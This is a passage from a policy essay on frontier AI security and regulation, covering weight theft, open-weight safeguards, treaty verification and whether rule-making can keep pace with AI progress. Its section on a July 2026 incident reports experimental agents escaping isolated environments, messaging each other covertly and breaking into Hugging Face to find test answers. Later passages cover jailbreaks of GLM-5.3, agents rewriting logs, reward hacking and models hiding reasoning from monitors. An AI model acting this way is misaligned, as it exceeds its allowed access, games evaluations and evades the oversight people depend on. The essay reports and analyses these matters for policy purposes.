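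SL5 is still mostly a research project. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a task force that is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026. Nevo wants a national programme to reach SL5.

A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still lose its lead if a rival learned how it built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. The rival would still need chips and data to use the method, so it would benefit more slowly than if it had stolen the weights.

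### What the law asks for

Current laws require developers to secure model weights but don't specify how much security is enough. The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Under the Code of Practice, each company sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights.

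California's reporting rules also have a gap, because a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If criminals copied a frontier model but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state, although a warning would be most useful in the weeks after the theft. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report the theft itself.

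### A model that let itself out

RAND's table lists only human attackers, but in July 2026 the threat came from the model. The clearest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published five weeks after it first admitted what had happened.

In May, OpenAI began training experimental models that it didn't intend to release. Agents running on them worked in isolated virtual computers, many without internet access. Some agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how far it had gone. Staff closed one route, rebuilt the service and restarted a set of cybersecurity tests, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways out.

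OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company couldn't say who was responsible. OpenAI's security alerts detected the agents on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI was marking them.

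OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it gives the models its customers use. When it later reran the tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The system OpenAI uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Several experts told Fortune that the models involved in the incident appeared to have reached the level OpenAI's safety framework calls "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It wrote only that its next models, the Astra class, "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

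Outside testers can have similar accidents. On 29 July, the evaluation firm Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had given OpenAI's models internet access. OpenAI reported that the target's made-up name happened to match a real website.

Rules that start at release, like the testing in OpenAI's own blueprint, would have missed the July incident, because the company never intended to release the model mainly responsible. This is why some laws and proposals cover internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally and to send the state regular summaries. The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would also cover unreleased models. Representative Jay Obernolte said in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that the bill had been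 "a long time in the making", so the timing was partly a coincidence.

Developers need to run unfinished models with fewer safeguards to find out what the models can do, so a law that required the full set of customer protections in every internal test would make the results less informative. Monitoring and isolation interfere much less with testing, and according to OpenAI, the July tests lacked them.

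### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

A developer that sells access to a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. If the developer publishes the model's weights, making the model "open-weight", only the refusal training, of these safeguards, stays with it.

The training is also fairly easy to undo. In the MIT experiment with the 1918 influenza virus, $200 of further training was enough. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists building models that resist such modification as an unsolved problem. Researchers have since had some success with leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover. That helps most with specialised knowledge, such as virology. It would be much harder with hacking, since a model that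 writes good software has already learned most of what hacking requires, and a user can always supply missing documents in the prompt.

The most important recent case is GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai held back for a time on safety grounds. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Z.ai also said it had added request screening, monitoring and refusal training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the release, simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

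Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has long argued that open-weight models lack protection. But the safety nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar result with the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

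Developers of closed models can fix a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. Publishing a model's weights permanently removes that option, which is why Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026), calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". For now, a regulator should assume that a determined user can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, and judge the release by what the model can do without them.

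### How far behind downloadable models are

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, though the exact gap depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), compared them on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026, between OpenAI's best models of March and April, while the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores are based on only a few tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

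The lag is shorter on general ability. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures it by finding when a closed model first scored as high as each open-weight model. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure depends partly on when it is measured.

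These numbers may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, from May 2026, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. Few people can run the strongest open models on their own machines. Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model small enough for one chip scores 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. A criminal could rent the chips, but would leave records with the company that owns them.

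### What a few months are worth

Rules on closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it while laboratories elsewhere publish models that are a few months behind. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made this argument in June 2026 about Anthropic's decision to limit who could use its Mythos models.

"Moot" seems too strong, because defenders can use the delay. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later. Software makers still have to repair those flaws. At a made-up rate of 1,500 a month, they would repair 9,750 of 10,000 in six and a half months, but only 4,500 in three. At that rate, the difference between Epoch's figure for cybersecurity and Raschka's for general ability amounts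 to more than 5,000 unrepaired flaws.

People disagree about how much damage an open-weight Mythos would have done. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published it in April, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little sign of new harm. A run of critical software flaws followed in October, including one in the PHP programming language. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, for example, but a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit it.

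A delay is less useful in biology than in software. Software makers can release a fix within days, whereas countries need years to stockpile protective equipment or improve their ability to make vaccines. A six-month warning about a model that helps novices engineer a virus would be too short for most of this preparation.

Theft of a closed model's weights would immediately end the delay before open models catch up, so securing those weights matters even when good open models exist. Access rules may also affect how long the delay lasts. In July 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of improperly distilling American models. If distillation is an important reason why open models keep up, tighter control over who can query closed models would lengthen the delay, but it would do little if Chinese laboratories mostly rely on their own research.

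### The case for open release

Users of a closed model depend on the company that provides it and on that company's government. Businesses that had built on Claude Fable 5 lost it without warning in June 2026. Mozilla's report on open AI uses this example, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). Nobody else can switch off a model that runs on the user's own machines or change it without notice, so a hospital that tested a downloaded model for missed allergies could keep using the version it tested.

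Open models also reach people that large companies serve badly. East African farmers use one to diagnose cassava disease in fields with no phone signal. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on a medical model that follows the organisation's humanitarian guidelines, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Because open models can run on site, patients' data need never leave the building. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly, while closed developers allow only a few auditors to do so.

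Defenders benefit as well. After the July break-in, Hugging Face asked closed American models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used one of Z.ai's GLM models instead, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) reports. The episode suggests that stronger refusals don't always make people safer. A closed developer could fix part of the problem by verifying defenders and giving them a less restricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

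Restrictions on open models would also be hard to enforce. When the White House suggested in July that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, businesses objected, and by the end of that week 235 had signed a letter against limits on open models. Law-abiding companies would obey a ban, but criminals could still download the models from somewhere else.

These arguments are strong for most models but weak for a few. Diagnosing cassava disease does not require knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious. A government could leave nearly all open release alone and still require developers to test a model with its refusals removed before publishing the weights, and to withhold any model that gave serious help with a biological weapon. The requirement would bind only developers within that government's reach, and the strongest open models now come from China. A rule with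 much effect on them would need China's agreement, and each side would want to check that the other was complying.

### Checking a training run without seeing the secrets

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could verify such agreements without giving away models, data or code. An inspector has to establish that a developer's declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing elsewhere.

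Take a developer that says it trained one model with 2 × 10^25 operations, using 10,000 chips for 100 days. A check might go roughly like this:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at 10,000 points during training and gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the file.
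2. The inspector picks 100 of the intervals between saved copies at random.
3. A small set of computers that both sides have examined, in a room that both sides guard, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results. Only "match" or "no match" leaves the room.
4. Power meters show how hard the chips worked over the 100 days.

If the developer had faked 3% of the intervals, 100 random checks would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. The power readings are used to detect hidden work. At the H100 speeds used earlier, 10,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. If the meters showed them running at that rate throughout, the developer would have to explain the 1.5 × 10^25 operations it had not reported.

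Chips don't give exactly the same result every time, so the comparison has to allow small differences, which a skilled cheater might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
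| Security features in chips | The chip itself records traces of what it runs | Some features are common, but a rival's chips are hard to trust and old ones may need replacing |
| Network taps | A device both sides have vetted reads the data passing between chips | Needs new devices and analysis, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements and repeated calculations confirm what the developer declared | Needs sensors, trusted computers and better ways to spot faked work |
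| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal hidden projects | States already do this, but can't easily show others their evidence |

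The three layers that rely on people are available now, but the three that rely on hardware will probably take years, because engineers have to design the devices, attack them to find weaknesses, and install them in data centres that rival governments control. Pilot projects at willing companies could start before any treaty exists.

Even a finished system would cover only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would miss someone fine-tuning a downloaded model on a few machines. It could prove that a run stayed under a limit, but not that the limit was sensible. A government could also use the equipment to spy on companies or shut down their chips, so Baker and colleagues want any enforcement to require approval from several parties.

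A regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier job because it can send inspectors and fine people who lie, but it still relies heavily on the company's logs. One simple protection is to put a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one and send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. Anyone who later changed an old entry would break the chain, and the regulator would notice. The chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when it was written, but it would help if an AI agent tried to hide an intrusion. In July OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an intruder with that much control can often rewrite the records of what it did.

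## Whether rule-making can keep up

An inspector can read a company's logs only if a law already requires the company to keep them and hand them over, so lawmakers have to finish a rule before the danger it addresses has spread. Some AI developers now appear to be speeding up, while legislatures mostly are not.

### How fast the models are improving

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of a series of its base models going back to GPT-3.5. Base models have been trained only to predict text. OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its own computer code that it keeps out of the training data. In natural logarithms, a loss of *L* means that the model typically gives a probability of e^−L to the piece of text that comes next. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 37%, GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. According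 to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these scores for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in February 2026, it fell 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

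Loss falling seven times as fast does not necessarily mean that danger grows seven times as fast, and the new rate may not last. The steep line covers less than a year and only a few models. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced its gains all at once around March. If so, the rate should drop again when the backlog runs out.

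In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

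Anthropic's figures lie in between. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current speed-up.

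The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may just have had the same jump as OpenAI a year later. OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's did not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures after reasoning models arrived, but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the pace. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied.

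At least one leading developer appears to have roughly doubled its pace of improvement on well-specified tests, though the reasons are disputed. Whatever the cause, a regulatory schedule designed for the pace of 2024 may already be too slow.

### Why automated research matters to a regulator

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It adds that this isn't inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

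Regulators would have trouble well before that point, because partial automation can already shorten the time between models. Suppose a company releases a major model every six months, and each one then helps it finish the next in 20% less time. The gaps between releases would keep shrinking, from 6 months to 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1. Over a two-year review cycle, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, officials would face seven new models instead of four, with the last two less than two months apart. Shortages of chips or data would probably stop this acceleration eventually. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would do so within 12 months, but said it might have missed one.

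Much of AI development also can't be seen from release dates. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Those models accounted for most of the speed-up that METR described.

Outside experts struggled to keep up even with unusual access. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research by 15 July, almost four months earlier.

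### How fast the rules are

The EU has postponed some of its AI rules. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as the bank's tool for recommending loans, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending regulation took effect that moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. According to Mondaq, the delay was meant to give organisations more time to prepare. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed were running late. Unless the dates move again, the duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

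The delay didn't affect the duties on general-purpose models. The same regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after xAI's Grok chatbot caused an outcry over such images. Lawmakers could act this quickly partly because a bill amending the Act was already under way.

American experience with cyber incidents is worse. In March 2022 Congress passed a law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define which companies and which incidents count. The agency had 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 to finish it, so the definition would have taken three and a half years even on schedule. It published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October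 2025 deadline for the final version. The definition was still unsettled when Khan reviewed OpenAI's legislative blueprint in 2026. Officials had decades of experience with hacking, and they will have much less experience when they have to define loss of control over an AI model.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act only seven weeks later, on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they split the draft into 11 bills because the whole would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In a statement from his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said Congress must ensure that the regulatory framework "keeps pace".

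The bill has moved slowly since, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and called the legislative process "frustratingly slow". By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

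The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. After enactment, the government would have 180 days to set up a confidential channel for incident reports (PolicyRisk, 2026). If Congress passed the law in June 2027, the channel would be due that December, 18 months after the discussion draft.

### A race of about seven months

Suppose testers discover on the day a model is released that it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended companies by itself. If confirming the finding takes a month and writing a rule takes six, about the same as the bill's 180 days, the rule takes effect seven months after release. Downloadable models have recently taken six to seven months to match hacking skills. At that pace, people the rule can't control would get the ability just as the rule takes effect, or up to a month earlier.

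A rule arrives in time only if *d* + *t* + *r* < *L*, where *d* is the delay before anyone notices the ability, *t* is the testing time, *r* is the rule-making time and *L* is the lag before downloadable models catch up. In the example, *d* + *t* + *r* is 0 + 1 + 6 = 7 months.

| What changes | When the rule takes effect | Compared with downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 7 | Up to a month late |
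| Testing takes a week | Month 6¼ | From a week late to three weeks early |
| Testers finish before release | Month 6 | Up to a month early |
| Rule-making takes three months | Month 4 | Two to three months early |
| Lawmakers finish the rule before release | Month 1 | Five to six months early |
| Both finish before release | Day of release | Six to seven months early |

Faster testing alone can save a month at most, so rule-making has to become much faster or happen before release. If the lag were only about three months, as it recently was for general ability, a rule that took three months to make would still be a month late, and only a rule that already existed would be in time.

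The example also favors the regulator. If testers miss the ability and customers discover it two months after release, the rule arrives in month 9. Companies usually then get time to comply. Someone who steals the weights also doesn't have to wait for a downloadable model.

### Writing the duty before the ability appears

Lawmakers can pass a rule before a model is released and have it take effect once a model shows a particular ability. For example, a law could require any developer whose model can reliably break into defended companies to limit access to verified users only within a week. The automatic triggers described earlier and the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks work this way.

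But a duty written in advance covers only abilities that somebody thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the author of its post on perplexity, proposes a limit that would not require anyone to predict abilities. Developers would agree on the limit, measured partly by pretraining loss, and promise not to exceed it until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out.

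Loss would be a poor trigger by itself, though, mainly because it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan (2026) explained this and other drawbacks of using loss as a limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index.

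| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what the task was meant to teach.

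Comparing companies is also difficult, but it can sometimes be done. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because the models split text into tokens in the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use its data.

A law could use several measures and apply to any model that crossed the limit on at least one of them. A limit on loss and another on the capability index could together have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Using several limits would also catch more harmless models, so crossing one should lead to closer examination, not an automatic ban.

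The choice of which models to measure matters as much. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. The FRONTIER Act uses that number to define a frontier model, so a capability trigger limited to models that meet the bill's definition would not have applied to most of Anthropic's releases this year.

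### Reporting the pace in confidence

Officials can't prepare for a faster pace if they don't know about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes quarterly reports on automated research, with four days' notice of any material change, which would keep them informed. The best evidence for such a duty is METR's work at Anthropic, where METR concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

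Confidentiality would help protect the kind of trade secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A report that only cleared officials could read wouldn't show other developers how to go faster, if the government could keep it secure. The FRONTIER Act already exempts the verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests.

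A legal duty to publish would also remove some excuses for delay. Mowshowitz expected securities law to keep Anthropic from publishing its loss figures until mid-December, because the company had just sold shares to the public. Anthropic published them ten days earlier, but another company's lawyers might be more cautious.

What goes into the report matters a good deal. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The company's models were improving about twice as fast. A form that asked only for staff estimates would collect the 12. METR used a better set of data, which included:

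- test scores for unreleased models;
- the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time;
- the compute used in each kind of training;
- spending on running AI agents;
- records of research that AI had done without help.

Quarterly reports still arrive late. A change at a random point in the quarter happens, on average, six weeks before the reporting date, about as long as Anthropic recently took between training runs. Timely disclosure would therefore depend mostly on the four-day notice, which a company gives only if it decides that a change is material.

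### Staff, and AI that helps them

Somebody has to read the reports and question them. Four METR researchers took 11 weeks to examine one company, Anthropic, which is 44 researcher-weeks. Examining six companies that closely every quarter would take 264 researcher-weeks, or about 20 people working full time. A government could easily afford that many people, but it would have to find ones with the right skills, and METR also relied on a lot of time from Anthropic's own experts.

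AI could speed up testing and officials' work, but the law limits the gain by requiring time for public comment. Suppose testing takes one month and rule-making takes six, with two months for public comment and four for officials to read comments, analyse evidence and draft. If AI halves the time for testing and officials' work, the rule takes effect after 4.5 months instead of seven, well ahead of downloadable models. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the process still takes 2.5 months, because the comment period lasts two.

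Officials would also have to trust the AI. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to catch misbehaviour, but Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still expects monitoring to catch specific acts, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if the independent monitoring models grow along with the models they watch. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to safety research, but probably not fast enough to match the speed-up he thinks possible in pretraining.

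### Slowing development instead

The argument for slowing AI down is that lawmakers can't write duties about abilities nobody has foreseen, so testing and rule-making can start only after those abilities appear. Hearings, comment periods and court challenges have a minimum length, because people need time to understand a proposal and object to it. If the time between new models keeps shrinking, it will eventually be shorter than that minimum, however many officials a government hires. After that, rules can keep up only if AI development slows down. Mowshowitz draws the strongest conclusion, that nobody should build such systems for now.

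OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the September call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Voluntary support has had little visible effect. METR found Anthropic still moving at double its old pace in the weeks that followed, and the company said in its stock market filing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

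A strong objection to a slowdown is that it needs nearly everything that fast regulation needs. Officials would have to define the pace, measure it, and check that no company was cheating. A limit on loss would miss progress from reinforcement learning, and a limit on compute would miss efficient models. Developers in other countries could carry on, and if only the leaders paused, downloadable models would catch up sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare. A pause would also have a large downside if gw and nostalgebraist are right that the recent jumps were one-off, because it would delay useful products to prevent an acceleration that was already ending.

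The reply is convincing against a general pause starting tomorrow, which no government could verify, but weaker against limits on particular steps. Kaplan suggests that a company wait before using a new frontier model internally to build the next one. If Anthropic finishes a model about every six weeks and each helps to build the next, a one-month wait would stretch the cycle to about ten weeks and give testers a month with the model before it sped up development. Evaluators based inside the company could already read access logs to check whether the model was used during the wait. Testers might still miss an unforeseen ability, and companies abroad could skip the wait, but lawmakers could write this rule without knowing what the next model will be able to do.
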